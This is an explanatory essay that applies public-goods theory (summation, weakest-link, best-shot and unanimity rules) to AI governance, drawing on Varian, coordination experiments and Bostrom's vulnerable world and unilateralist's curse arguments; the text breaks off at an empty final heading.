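# One actor can do the harm, all must join for the benefit: public-goods theory applied to AI

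## What do weakest-link, best-shot and unanimity mean?

Public-goods theory is the branch of economics that studies things people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide them, such as clean air or the eradication of smallpox. It has a few exact terms for how separate contributions combine into one result, and these terms apply to a contrast in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). If one developer releases a system that helps its users make a dangerous pathogen, everyone faces the danger, however careful the other developers have been. But if several states agree to check one another's largest training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models) and one state with large data centres refuses to join, the others may gain little, because they would be holding back while a rival carried on unmonitored.

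In both cases a single actor spoils the outcome, the developer by acting and the state by staying out. Economists would describe both with the same formula, so this section sets out the formulas before judging how alike the cases are.

### Public goods, club goods and relevant parties

A good is public if nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use does not leave less for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) sorts goods by these two properties and gives international examples. A stable climate is a public good. An oil reserve that straddles a border is a private good, because its owners can keep others out and every barrel they burn is gone. Ocean fish stocks are a common good, because outsiders can fish them too and each catch leaves fewer fish. A satellite network is a club good, because its members can exclude outsiders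 and share it without using it up.

Clubs are easier to fund because they can charge their users. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations, counts the Suez Canal and air-traffic systems as clubs and notes that tolls can finance them. No one can charge a toll for a stable climate, because those who refuse to pay get it anyway.

AI policy involves both public goods and club goods. Safety from a released pathogen is a public good, since no group of states could keep it for themselves. The reports from a verification scheme, which checks that parties keep to what they agreed, could be a club good, because the members can decide who reads them. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish safety, which reaches everybody, from the standards, tests and expertise that produce it, which their owners can withhold.

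"Everyone must join" seldom means every state on Earth. It means every relevant party, which is any actor able to undo the result by staying out. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to make much difference to the climate. They are therefore not relevant parties to that problem, but they are relevant to eradicating polio, which can succeed only if all countries coordinate. For a pact on the largest training runs, the relevant parties might be a handful of states and companies. The list would be far longer for a harm that a small team could cause with a downloaded model.

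### The three classic rules

An aggregation rule is the function that turns individual contributions into the total everyone receives. *Global Public Goods*, a survey by Buchholz and Sandler (2021), treats it as a property separate from non-rivalry, non-excludability and the distance over which the benefits spread. Goods in the same category above can therefore have different aggregation rules. Sandler, for instance, presents air-traffic control as a club good whose overall level depends on the country that contributes least.

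Standard public-goods theory added the contributions together. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) recounts that the economist Jack Hirshleifer extended the theory in 1983 to cases where the smallest or the largest contribution determines how much of the good is provided. Here x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the contributions of n parties and G is the total.

Under the summation rule, the level of the public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way, since a tonne cut by Brazil helps the climate as much as a tonne cut by Germany.

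Under the weakest-link rule, the level of the public good equals the smallest individual contribution, G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island whose residents each build the stretch of dyke along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the height of that stretch determines how well the whole island is protected, and building higher elsewhere adds no protection.

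Under the best-shot rule, the largest single contribution sets the level of the public good, so G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If several laboratories search for a vaccine, the one that puts in the most effort makes the breakthrough for everyone, and the others' work adds nothing.

Suppose three parties contribute 5, 3 and 1. The table shows the total under each rule before and after one party adds one unit.

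| Rule | Contributions 5, 3, 1 | Smallest contributor adds one (5, 3, 2) | Largest contributor adds one (6, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best-shot | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The same object can fall under any of the rules, depending on how it works. Varian illustrates this with a city under attack in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper about the reliability of computer systems. If the strength of the city's one wall depends on the combined work of all the builders, the sum of their efforts counts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, the minimum effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the maximum effort counts. Varian adds that many systems mix the three.

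A variant of summation gives each party its own weight, so that G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Sandler uses it for acid rain and for outbreaks such as Ebola, where one country's effort cannot fully substitute for another's.

### Thresholds and unanimity

Under the threshold rule, the benefit appears once at least k of the n parties take part, where k is smaller than n. Let xᵢ be 1 if party i joins and 0 if it stays out. Then G = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ is at least k, and G = 0 otherwise. Sandler instead defines the threshold by the total amount contributed. For example, a tsunami early-warning system yields nothing until contributions pass a certain amount. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had a threshold based on the number of parties. Anomaly describes how its trade sanctions against countries that refused to comply applied once a quorum had signed.

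When k equals n, the rule is unanimity, and the benefit appears only if every relevant party takes part. With five relevant parties, for example, four signatures produce no benefit. Unanimity is the weakest-link rule applied to a yes-or-no choice, because if taking part counts as 1 and staying out as 0, the smallest number is 1 only when everyone takes part.

Despite its name, a unanimity rule need not involve a vote. Sometimes the rule comes from the nature of the task, as with polio, where one remaining reservoir of the virus is enough to keep the disease going. Sometimes drafters choose it, as when a treaty takes effect only after all the named states ratify it. Drafters can change the second kind of rule but can do little about the first.

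*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than individual companies or countries. This common advice works under a threshold rule if the coalition is large enough, but under a unanimity rule a coalition that lacks one relevant party achieves nothing, whatever its size.

### Softer versions of the same rules

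Pure weakest-link and best-shot cases are rare. Arce and Sandler argue that most international problems follow looser versions, called weaker-link and better-shot. Under a weaker-link rule, the smallest contribution has the greatest effect on the total, the next smallest has the next greatest effect, and so on. In one of their examples, two parties each get a benefit of 2 when only one of them contributes a single unit, whereas a strict weakest-link rule would give them 0. A second unit raises the benefit to 4 if the other party contributes it, but only to 3 if the same party does. One of their weaker-link cases is protection against computer viruses. A network is safer when its careless users become careful, but the careful ones still gain something from extra precautions.

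In their better-shot example, one unit from one party yields a benefit of 4. A second unit raises the benefit to 7 if the same party supplies it and to 6 if the other party does, so concentrating the effort is better, though the smaller effort still adds something. Polio research fits this pattern better than one in which only the largest effort counts, because Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed different vaccines and the second-best one still brought benefits.

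Brooks argues in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that even the island is not a strict weakest-link example, because an islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland side. Suppose two people split a square island down the middle. Each has a sea frontage equal to two sides of the square, and a full private ring costs as much as three sides. If one resident builds a ring and the other then fortifies only the coast, they pay for five sides in total, compared with four if they had cooperated. Cooperation still saves money, but the careful resident no longer depends on the careless one for survival.

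That objection also applies to AI. To the extent that a state can protect itself from a dangerous system released elsewhere, for example by hardening its networks or stockpiling vaccines, its safety does not depend only on the smallest effort made anywhere in the world. The strict weakest-link rule holds only for harms that no state can keep out on its own.

### Largest harm, smallest restraint

"Best-shot" sounds like praise, which causes confusion when people apply it to dangers. It means that the largest contribution determines the outcome, and a contribution can be a harmful act. Let hᵢ be the harmfulness of the most dangerous thing actor i does, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). If a single actor can do the harm alone, and everyone suffers the worst thing that anyone does, total harm is max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), which makes it best-shot in harmful acts.

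Now define a party's restraint as rᵢ = 1 − hᵢ, and safety as 1 minus the total harm. It follows that

safety = 1 − max(h₁, …, hₙ) = min(1 − h₁, …, 1 − hₙ) = min(r₁, …, rₙ).

The middle step works because the party that does the most harm also shows the least restraint. Suppose three developers have harm scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Total harm is the highest score, 0.9, so safety is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Their restraint scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the lowest of these is also 0.1. If the two careful developers become perfectly careful, safety stays at 0.1.

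Calling AI catastrophe a best-shot harm therefore makes the same claim as calling AI safety a weakest-link good. Blomquist and colleagues use the weakest-link wording. They write that unsafe development in any location could create risks for all, and they compare this to disease control, which requires surveillance everywhere because an outbreak in one place can cross borders. Their best-shot category for AI safety covers research breakthroughs that one group could make and everyone could then use. Discovering a safety technique can depend on the largest single effort, although the protection it gives depends on the developer who does least to apply it.

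All of this assumes that the worst act decides the outcome. Where damage adds up from many small acts, as it might with fraud or spam, the summation rule describes it better, and no single actor has much effect on the total.

### Joining a scheme, and what happens if nobody does anything

A coordination tool is an AI system that helps parties find, negotiate, check or enforce an agreement. Verification tools check whether each party is keeping its commitments, for instance by confirming how much computing power a declared training run used. Mediation tools help parties find terms they can all accept, and arbitration tools settle disputes between parties that have agreed to be bound by the ruling. If such a tool is useful only when every relevant party uses it, its benefit is the minimum of the individual decisions to join. Counting each decision as 1 for joining and 0 for refusing, a single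 refusal brings that minimum to 0.

Arce and Sandler class the verification of treaties as better-shot and their enforcement as weaker-link. Watching other countries and agreeing to be watched are different contributions to verification, so the classification is compatible with the example of the state that refuses to join. One country with excellent satellites can observe a great deal on behalf of everybody, but it cannot consent on another country's behalf to inspectors inside a data centre.

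Restraint and joining can both be written as minimums, because a good outcome needs everyone in both cases. The two cases differ in what happens by default. Let aᵢ be 1 if party i acts and 0 if it does nothing, where acting means releasing the dangerous system in the first case and joining the scheme in the second. The harm occurs if max(a₁, …, aₙ) = 1, which takes only one act, and the scheme works if min(a₁, …, aₙ) = 1, which takes all n. If nobody acts, every aᵢ is 0, so there is no catastrophe and no scheme.

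If ten parties each have a 5% chance of acting, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one acts and the harm occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance that all ten act and the scheme works is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. For the scheme to have even odds, each party would need about a 93% chance of joining. Real governments and companies watch and influence one another, so the independence is artificial and the exact figures mean little, but the asymmetry does not depend on them.

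Barrett's *Why cooperate?* gives weakest links one chapter and "mutual restraint", meaning agreement on what states ought not to do, another. This roughly reflects a difference in defaults, since a state can honour a ban by doing nothing but has to act to help eradicate a disease. That difference justifies separate chapters, even though the outcome in both cases depends on whichever state contributes least.

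The default favours safety only if restraint means doing nothing. For a developer that already trains powerful systems, restraint includes running safety tests, guarding the model against theft and sometimes delaying a profitable release. Under their weakest-link heading, Blomquist and colleagues call for basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever AI is developed or deployed, which someone has to provide and pay for. A company that does nothing extra skips the tests, so the default no longer favours safety.

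## Who contributes under each rule, and how much?

A developer deciding whether to pay for safety tests is choosing how much to contribute to everyone's protection. Its choice depends on what that protection is worth to it, what the tests cost and what it expects other developers to do. The aggregation rule determines whether one party's effort can replace another's. Economists have predicted who contributes under each rule and checked the predictions in experiments with paid volunteers. Predictions for the weakest-link rule are much more accurate for pairs than for large groups.

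### What one agent would do alone

Varian models two agents who look after a system that either works or fails. Agent i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and a working system is worth vᵢ to it. The aggregation rule F combines the two efforts into one number, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. More combined effort raises P, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Agent i's expected payoff is

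vᵢ · P(F(x₁, x₂)) − cᵢ · xᵢ.

An agent working alone would add effort until the extra chance of success was worth no more than it cost. This happens where v · P′(x) = c, with P′(x) the rate at which the probability of success rises with effort. The effort at that point is the agent's solo level. Since P′ falls as effort grows, an agent with a higher benefit-cost ratio, v/c, has a higher solo level.

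Suppose P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so that each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk of failure, and suppose each unit lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Since P′(x) = e^(−x), an agent that values success at v stops where v · e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln v and a failure probability of 1/v. An agent that values success at 10 puts in 2.30 units and has a 90% chance of success, while one that values it at 2 puts in 0.69 units and has a 50% chance.

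### When one agent's effort can replace another's

Under the summation rule, each agent wants the total to reach the level it would choose alone, and supplies only what the other leaves missing. Suppose two agents value success at 10 and 2. The first wants a total of 2.30 and will make up whatever the second doesn't provide, so the second does best by providing nothing. The only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice, is therefore for the first to provide 2.30 and the second nothing. The second agent is free riding, since it gets a 90% chance of success without contributing.

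Free riding also holds down total effort, because whoever contributes ignores what success is worth to the others. If ten agents each value success at 10, the equilibrium chance of success stays at 90%, although their combined value of 100 would justify enough effort to reach 99%. The agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio does the work, even if another could do it at lower cost.

Under the best-shot rule, the agent who does all the work need not be the keenest, so Varian is too quick to treat the rule as equivalent to summation, where the keenest agent does it all. Suppose two agents value success at 10 and 4. If the less keen one contributes its solo level of 1.39 units, success is 75% likely and the keener one gets 7.5 while contributing nothing. Doing the work itself would bring it only 9 − 2.30 = 6.70, so it stays idle. There are therefore two equilibria, one with a 90% chance of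 success and one with 75%, and each agent prefers the one in which the other does the work.

### When everyone's effort is needed

An agent cannot free ride under the weakest-link rule, because the result is never better than its own effort. Each agent's best reply is to match the other, up to its solo level. Any common level of effort between zero and the lower of the two solo levels is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

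Suppose both agents value success at 10 and both put in 1 unit. This is an equilibrium, because doing more would leave the minimum at 1 and doing less would lose more in the chance of success than it saved in effort. Both putting in 2 units is also an equilibrium, and so is both doing nothing. The best equilibrium is 2.30 units each, which gives a 90% chance of success. The pair would choose the same amount if they acted as one. An extra unit of protection would then take 2 units of effort, because both must supply it, and would be worth 20 · P′(x), so the joint optimum solves 20 · e^(−x) = 2.

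If one agent now values success at 2, it will contribute at most 0.69 units, and the keener agent has no reason to contribute more. The agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the level for both, and even the best equilibrium gives only a 50% chance of success. The joint optimum solves 12 · e^(−x) = 2, which gives 1.79 units each and an 83% chance of success. Hirshleifer (1985) points out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that between the levels the two agents would choose alone, a change can benefit one only at the other's expense. The reluctant agent would lose by moving up to 1.79 units unless the keener one paid it to do so.

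### Paying the reluctant agent

At the joint optimum, extra effort raises the probability of success at a rate of 1/6 per unit. The reluctant agent values success at 2, so this is worth 1/3 per unit to it, and it will exert the optimal effort only if each unit costs it no more than 1/3. The keener agent can arrange this by paying two-thirds of the reluctant agent's costs, and gains by doing so.

| Arrangement | Effort each | Chance of success | Keener agent's payoff | Reluctant agent's payoff |
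|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium, no payments | 0.69 | 50% | 4.31 | 0.31 |
| Keener agent pays two-thirds of the other's costs | 1.79 | 83% | 5.35 | 1.07 |
| Keener agent pays 56%, the share it likes best | 1.50 | 78% | 5.44 | 0.89 |
| Court enforces 1.79 units from each | 1.79 | 83% | 6.54 | −0.13 |

If the keener agent chose the share, it would stop at about 56%, a little short of the joint optimum. The payment must also depend on effort. A flat gift would leave the reluctant agent at 0.69 units, because it would not change the cost of the next unit. The keener agent therefore needs some way to observe the other's effort. For 1.79 units of effort, any payment between 0.43 and 2.23 leaves both agents better off than no deal, so they can bargain over the amount. The upper figure exceeds the reluctant agent's entire cost.

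The last row of the table applies Varian's legal remedy, a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care, and an agent that falls short of it pays the other's losses if the system fails. Strict liability, under which an agent pays however careful it was, does not work. The agent due compensation would get the same whether or not the system failed, so it would make no effort, and under the weakest-link rule that would bring the whole system to zero. Under a negligence rule, it is an equilibrium for both agents to meet the standard. Varian notes that other equilibria remain, but a published standard gives everyone an obvious one to settle on.

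In the example, the negligence rule and the two-thirds payment produce the same effort and the same total payoff, but the reluctant agent loses under the negligence rule and gains under the payment. A government can impose a due-care standard on companies within its borders. A state that would end up at −0.13 has no reason to voluntarily accept a court that enforces such a standard, so payments look more promising between states.

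### What agents do not know about each other

Varian assumes that agents know each other's costs and values. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, drop that assumption. Their motivating case is two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to whichever country guards them less well. Each country knows its own cost of guarding but not the other's, and any effort beyond the other's level is wasted. Each therefore does less than it would like both to do.

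The loss can be large. In one of their examples, with two players and costs between 0 and 1 that tend to be low, the best equilibrium provides one-third of a unit on average, while the formulas would give one-half if both players knew both costs. Barbieri and Malueg show that letting the players tell each other their exact costs can close this gap, because honest disclosure is then an equilibrium. Honesty is no longer an equilibrium if security rules allow only a vague message about whether conditions are favourable. Countries that keep their intelligence secret are closer to this second case.

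### Group size and the order of moves

If agents are identical, the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule stays optimal however many there are. Real parties differ, though, and each newcomer may be more reluctant than all the others, which lowers the chance of success. Suppose every agent values success at 10 and each has a cost per unit drawn at random, with all values between 0 and 5 equally likely. With two agents, the average chance of success in the best equilibrium is 67%. With nine it is 55%, because the highest cost tends to be higher in a larger group. Under summation, the average rises from 83% to 95%, because the agent with the lowest cost does the work and a larger group is likely to include one with a lower cost.

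The order of moves also matters. When agents act in turn under summation, the first can leave the work to the second. If the agent who values success at 10 goes before the one who values it at 4, it contributes nothing, the other puts in 1.39 units, and the chance of success falls from 90% to 75%. Varian therefore advises having the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. That agent will contribute nothing, and the other will then do the full amount.

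Under the weakest-link rule, acting in turn leaves only the best of the original equilibria. The first agent knows that the second will match it, up to the second agent's solo level, so it has no reason to fear wasted effort. Acting in turn removes the agents' doubts about each other, but it doesn't make a reluctant agent contribute more. An agent that values success at 2 still stops at 0.69 units, whoever moves first.

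### Weaker links and better shots

Softer rules change these results more than their names suggest. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyse a family of rules with one adjustable number, ρ:

G = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the β's are weights. When ρ is 1 the rule is a weighted sum. As ρ becomes very negative, the total approaches the smallest contribution, and as it becomes very large, the total approaches the largest. With ρ = −1 and weights of one-third each, contributions of 5, 3 and 1 give a total of 1.96. Adding one unit to the smallest raises that to 2.90, and adding it to the largest raises it only to 2.00.

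Under standard assumptions about preferences, Cornes and Hartley prove that a weaker-link rule has exactly one equilibrium, so the long range of equilibria occurs only under the strict minimum rule. They also show that as a weaker-link rule approaches the strict minimum, its equilibrium converges to one point in that range, usually not the best one. This undercuts Hirshleifer's and Varian's argument that agents will naturally choose the equilibrium everyone prefers. Better-shot rules usually have several equilibria, as the best-shot example above does.

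Arce and Sandler show that softening a weakest-link rule can bring free riding back. In one of their weaker-link games, two players can each give 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If one player gives a single unit and the other gives nothing, both get a benefit of 3, and if each gives one unit, both get 4. A lone contributor therefore nets 1 while the other player nets 3, so each prefers that the other contribute. If players do not randomise, the only equilibria have one player giving one unit and the other giving nothing. If both gave two units, each would net 4, but either could raise their own payoff to 4.5 by cutting back to one.

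When each player can contribute only 0 or 1 unit and decides by a private coin toss, nobody contributes a quarter of the time and the average payoff is 1.5. If one public coin toss picks the contributor instead, the average rises to 2. Arce and Sandler give the coin's role to international institutions, which can send a signal that all parties see and gain from following.

### What happens in the laboratory

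Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the three classic rules with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Some played in turn, and others chose at the same time by sealed bid. Theory predicts the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. Results from the games played in turn strongly confirmed this, while results from the sealed-bid games moved only part of the way towards the prediction. The volunteers played in pairs, but Gillet and Van Vugt note that efficient play also held up fairly well in later experiments with three players.

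High effort did not last in larger groups. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort. A player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone chose, minus $0.10 times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

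The players had no conflict of interest, and everyone did best if all chose 7. Yet over ten rounds the groups quickly fell to 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann 2006), a survey of such experiments, reports that groups soon reached the best outcome when the experimenters removed the penalty for choosing above the minimum, but most fell back when the penalty returned. It also reports that fixed pairs reached the best outcome, while players who met a new partner each round did not.

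Arithmetic accounts for much of the effect of group size. Suppose each of the other players chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays more on average than the guaranteed $0.70 from choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one-half. A player with one partner must be more than 50% sure of that person, while a player with 15 others, each acting independently, must be more than 95% sure of every one of them.

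Researchers disagree about how general coordination failure is. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that it is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. They point to experiments in which bigger rewards for the best outcome or lower effort costs improved coordination, and to a two-player game in which two-way communication eliminated failure. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel are more pessimistic in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011). They say that stable and fully efficient outcomes are virtually absent in groups of more than seven, and that communication and leadership have mixed effects once groups grow beyond a few people. Their view is the relevant one for a pact among many parties, because the successes come mostly from small groups.

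Riedl and colleagues tried a different remedy, letting players choose their partners. They used the payoffs of the 1990 game, with groups of 8 and 24 playing 30 rounds. In half of the treatments, everyone had to interact with everyone else. In the other half, two players interacted only if both agreed, and a player's earnings depended on the lowest number among their own partners, scaled down if they had few partners.

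| Group size | Partners | Average number chosen | Average lowest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fixed | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 | Chosen | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 | Fixed | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 | Chosen | 6.83 | 5.41 |

Players kept the numbers high by excluding low choosers. In the groups of 8, a player who had chosen at least as high a number as a partner lost that partner in only 0.6% of cases. A player with the lowest number among a partner's contacts lost the link 38.5% of the time. Most of the excluded players then raised their numbers, and the other players let them back in. By about the tenth round, nearly everyone was choosing 7 and interacting with everyone else. In about half of the cases, the excluder lost money in the short run, so players were giving up earnings to enforce the norm. There were only three groups of 24 in each condition, but the gap between the two conditions was very large.

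The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that partner choice helps even when exclusion doesn't materially harm the person excluded. Still, exclusion protects careful players only if a careless player's low number stops counting once the careful players cut the link. This is true of a shared computer network, whose members can disconnect an insecure machine, but not of a pathogen that spreads whether or not its makers have trading partners.

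*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, by Simon Gächter and co-authors, also tested the predictions about free riding under summation. Pairs of players gave either in turn or at the same time. As Varian's theory predicts, giving in turn lowered the total. But first movers gained less than predicted, because when a first mover gave little, some second movers punished them by giving less than was in their own interest. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, likewise found that selfish predictions tend to fail when the equilibrium splits the payoffs unequally. Summation and best-shot theory are therefore least reliable when they predict that one agent provides the whole contribution.

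### From students to states

Most of the players in the experiments of Riedl and colleagues were business and economics students, who earned about €15 each. The best possible round was worth 65 cents. Governments face far larger stakes, but in the theory effort depends on the ratio of benefit to cost, so students and states with the same ratio should behave alike. The main difficulty in applying the results to states is probably that nobody knows their ratio, or whether they agree on it.

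Coordination is harder in the laboratory than in diplomacy in some ways and easier in others. Players in the 1990 game could not talk, sign anything or pay one another. States can do all of these, and they also decide through committees, which may help. Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which five teams coordinated better than five individuals. But players in the laboratory all have the same payoffs, know one another's payoffs and gain when the others do well. Rival states may have none of these advantages, and the weakest-link game does not describe a government that wants its rival to fall behind.

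Some evidence comes from states that signed the Helsinki Protocol, a 1985 treaty on sulphur emissions in Europe. Arce and Sandler recount that most signatories had already made the required 30% cut, or were well on the way to it, when they adopted the treaty. On average, countries had achieved two-thirds of the cut before negotiators drafted the text. The states had mostly promised what they would have done anyway, as the theory of voluntary contributions predicts.

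The weakest-link experiments support the narrow claim that even people who share a goal and know the payoffs can end up at the worst outcome because each doubts the others. The remedies are harder to apply to states, since players learned to trust one another by watching early rounds go wrong, and a state that suffers a catastrophe may not get another chance. An experiment by the economist Roberto Weber, described by Riedl and colleagues, avoided some of that early failure by starting with a small group and adding players slowly. Groups of up to nine built this way kept their effort above the minimum, though they rarely reached the best outcome.

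## When can a single actor cause an AI catastrophe?

The weakest-link rule applies strictly to AI safety only if one actor alone can do damage that nobody else can block. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that some technology will eventually give people that power.

### Easy weapons and hard ones

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states now have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make a bomb. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and batteries.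 Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

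The damage from each act matters as much as how easy the act is. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

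His other scenarios also differ in how many actors the disaster requires, so different aggregation rules fit them.

| Bostrom's scenario | Who does the damage | Rule that fits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Hundreds of individuals, each destroying a city | Summation |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | One small group | Best-shot |
| Safe first strike | A powerful state that gains by attacking first | Best-shot |
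| Worse global warming | A great many people, each doing slight damage | Summation |
| Surprising strangelets | Anyone who runs a physics experiment with a hidden, planet-destroying flaw | Best-shot |

The world can be vulnerable even if no single actor could devastate it. In the easy-nukes case, one bomber destroys one city, and civilisation falls because many people do the same. Coordination would not help in the strangelets case, because Bostrom stipulates that even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with the experiment, believing it safe. The AI equivalent is a system that every developer wrongly believes to be harmless. Better testing might prevent that disaster, but a treaty requiring unanimous consent would not.

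The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy. The lack of data weakens any claim that the trend is already under way, but it is weaker evidence against a new capability emerging, since data from before 1945 would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

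### Which safety work depends on the least careful?

Blomquist and colleagues classify safety work rather than disasters, and only part of that work fits the single-actor pattern. They class monitoring as weakest-link, research breakthroughs as best-shot, and work that needs many contributions, such as developing common standards for assessing AI systems, as aggregate effort. They compare aggregate-effort work with the control of ozone-depleting chemicals, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part.

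The standards example is less clear-cut than its heading suggests. Many countries can help write a standard, which makes drafting a summation problem. But Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with looser rules. If developers can move freely, enforcement is a weakest-link problem, because the loosest jurisdiction determines how carefully the most mobile developers work.

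They also caution that an international agreement wastes time if each organisation could take the measure alone, and that pressure on individual firms wastes time if the measure needs coordination between countries. For example, a company can protect its own users from a faulty product without a treaty, but it can't protect them from another company's pathogen-design tool.

### Ten actors, 5% each

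In the earlier example, ten independent actors with a 5% chance each had a 40% chance that at least one would cause harm. If those are yearly chances of causing a disaster and nothing changes for five years, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 92%. Nobody has measured the 5%, but the calculation shows how a risk that looks tolerable in each actor becomes large across the group.

Making one of the ten actors perfectly safe lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe only from 40% to 37%. Halving the number of actors lowers it to 23%, and halving each actor's chance of causing one has almost the same effect.

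If the actors differ, the most dangerous one matters most. If nine actors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 36%, assuming the risks are independent. Eliminating the risk from the nine careful actors would only lower this to 30%, while reducing the tenth actor's risk to 1% would lower it to less than 10%. Under a strict best-shot rule, the overall risk would equal the largest individual risk, which is close to the result in this case.

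The number of actors able to cause a disaster can also grow enormously. If it reached a million, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 63%. The more people a technology empowers, the more likely it is that they include one of the few people Bostrom describes as having apocalyptic motives.

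### How good intentions can go wrong

Nobody in the ten-actor example needs to be malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which every member wants the best for everyone and any member can act alone. Each member estimates the value of the act and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the member who overestimates the value most decides for the whole group.

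Let V be the act's true value, and let F(x) be the probability that a judge's error in estimating V is below x. Each judge approves the act if their estimate is positive, so if V is negative, a judge wrongly approves it with probability p = 1 − F(−V). With N independent judges, the probability that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose several judges each estimate the value of an act that is truly worth −1, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A judge approves the act only if their error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. At least one of five judges approves 58% of the time, and at least one of ten approves 82% of the time. Each judge is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it, but one judge's underestimate doesn't stop another from acting.

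Errors of judgment can also block a good project when everyone must consent. If all five actors must agree to a project truly worth +1, each wrongly refuses 16% of the time, so there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses and blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest errors about the common good.

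The table shows how often each act goes ahead if the five judges follow different decision rules.

| Rule for five judges | Act worth −1 goes ahead | Act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three must approve | 3% | 97% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote, which is a threshold rule, avoids most errors of both kinds, but it works only if the minority cannot act anyway. If five laboratories voted three to two against publishing a dangerous method, either of the two that lost could still publish it.

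Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether that did harm. They are more confident that harm came from the rabbits that Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought to Australia in 1859. Austin expected that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one person to do it.

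### Can careful judges escape the curse?

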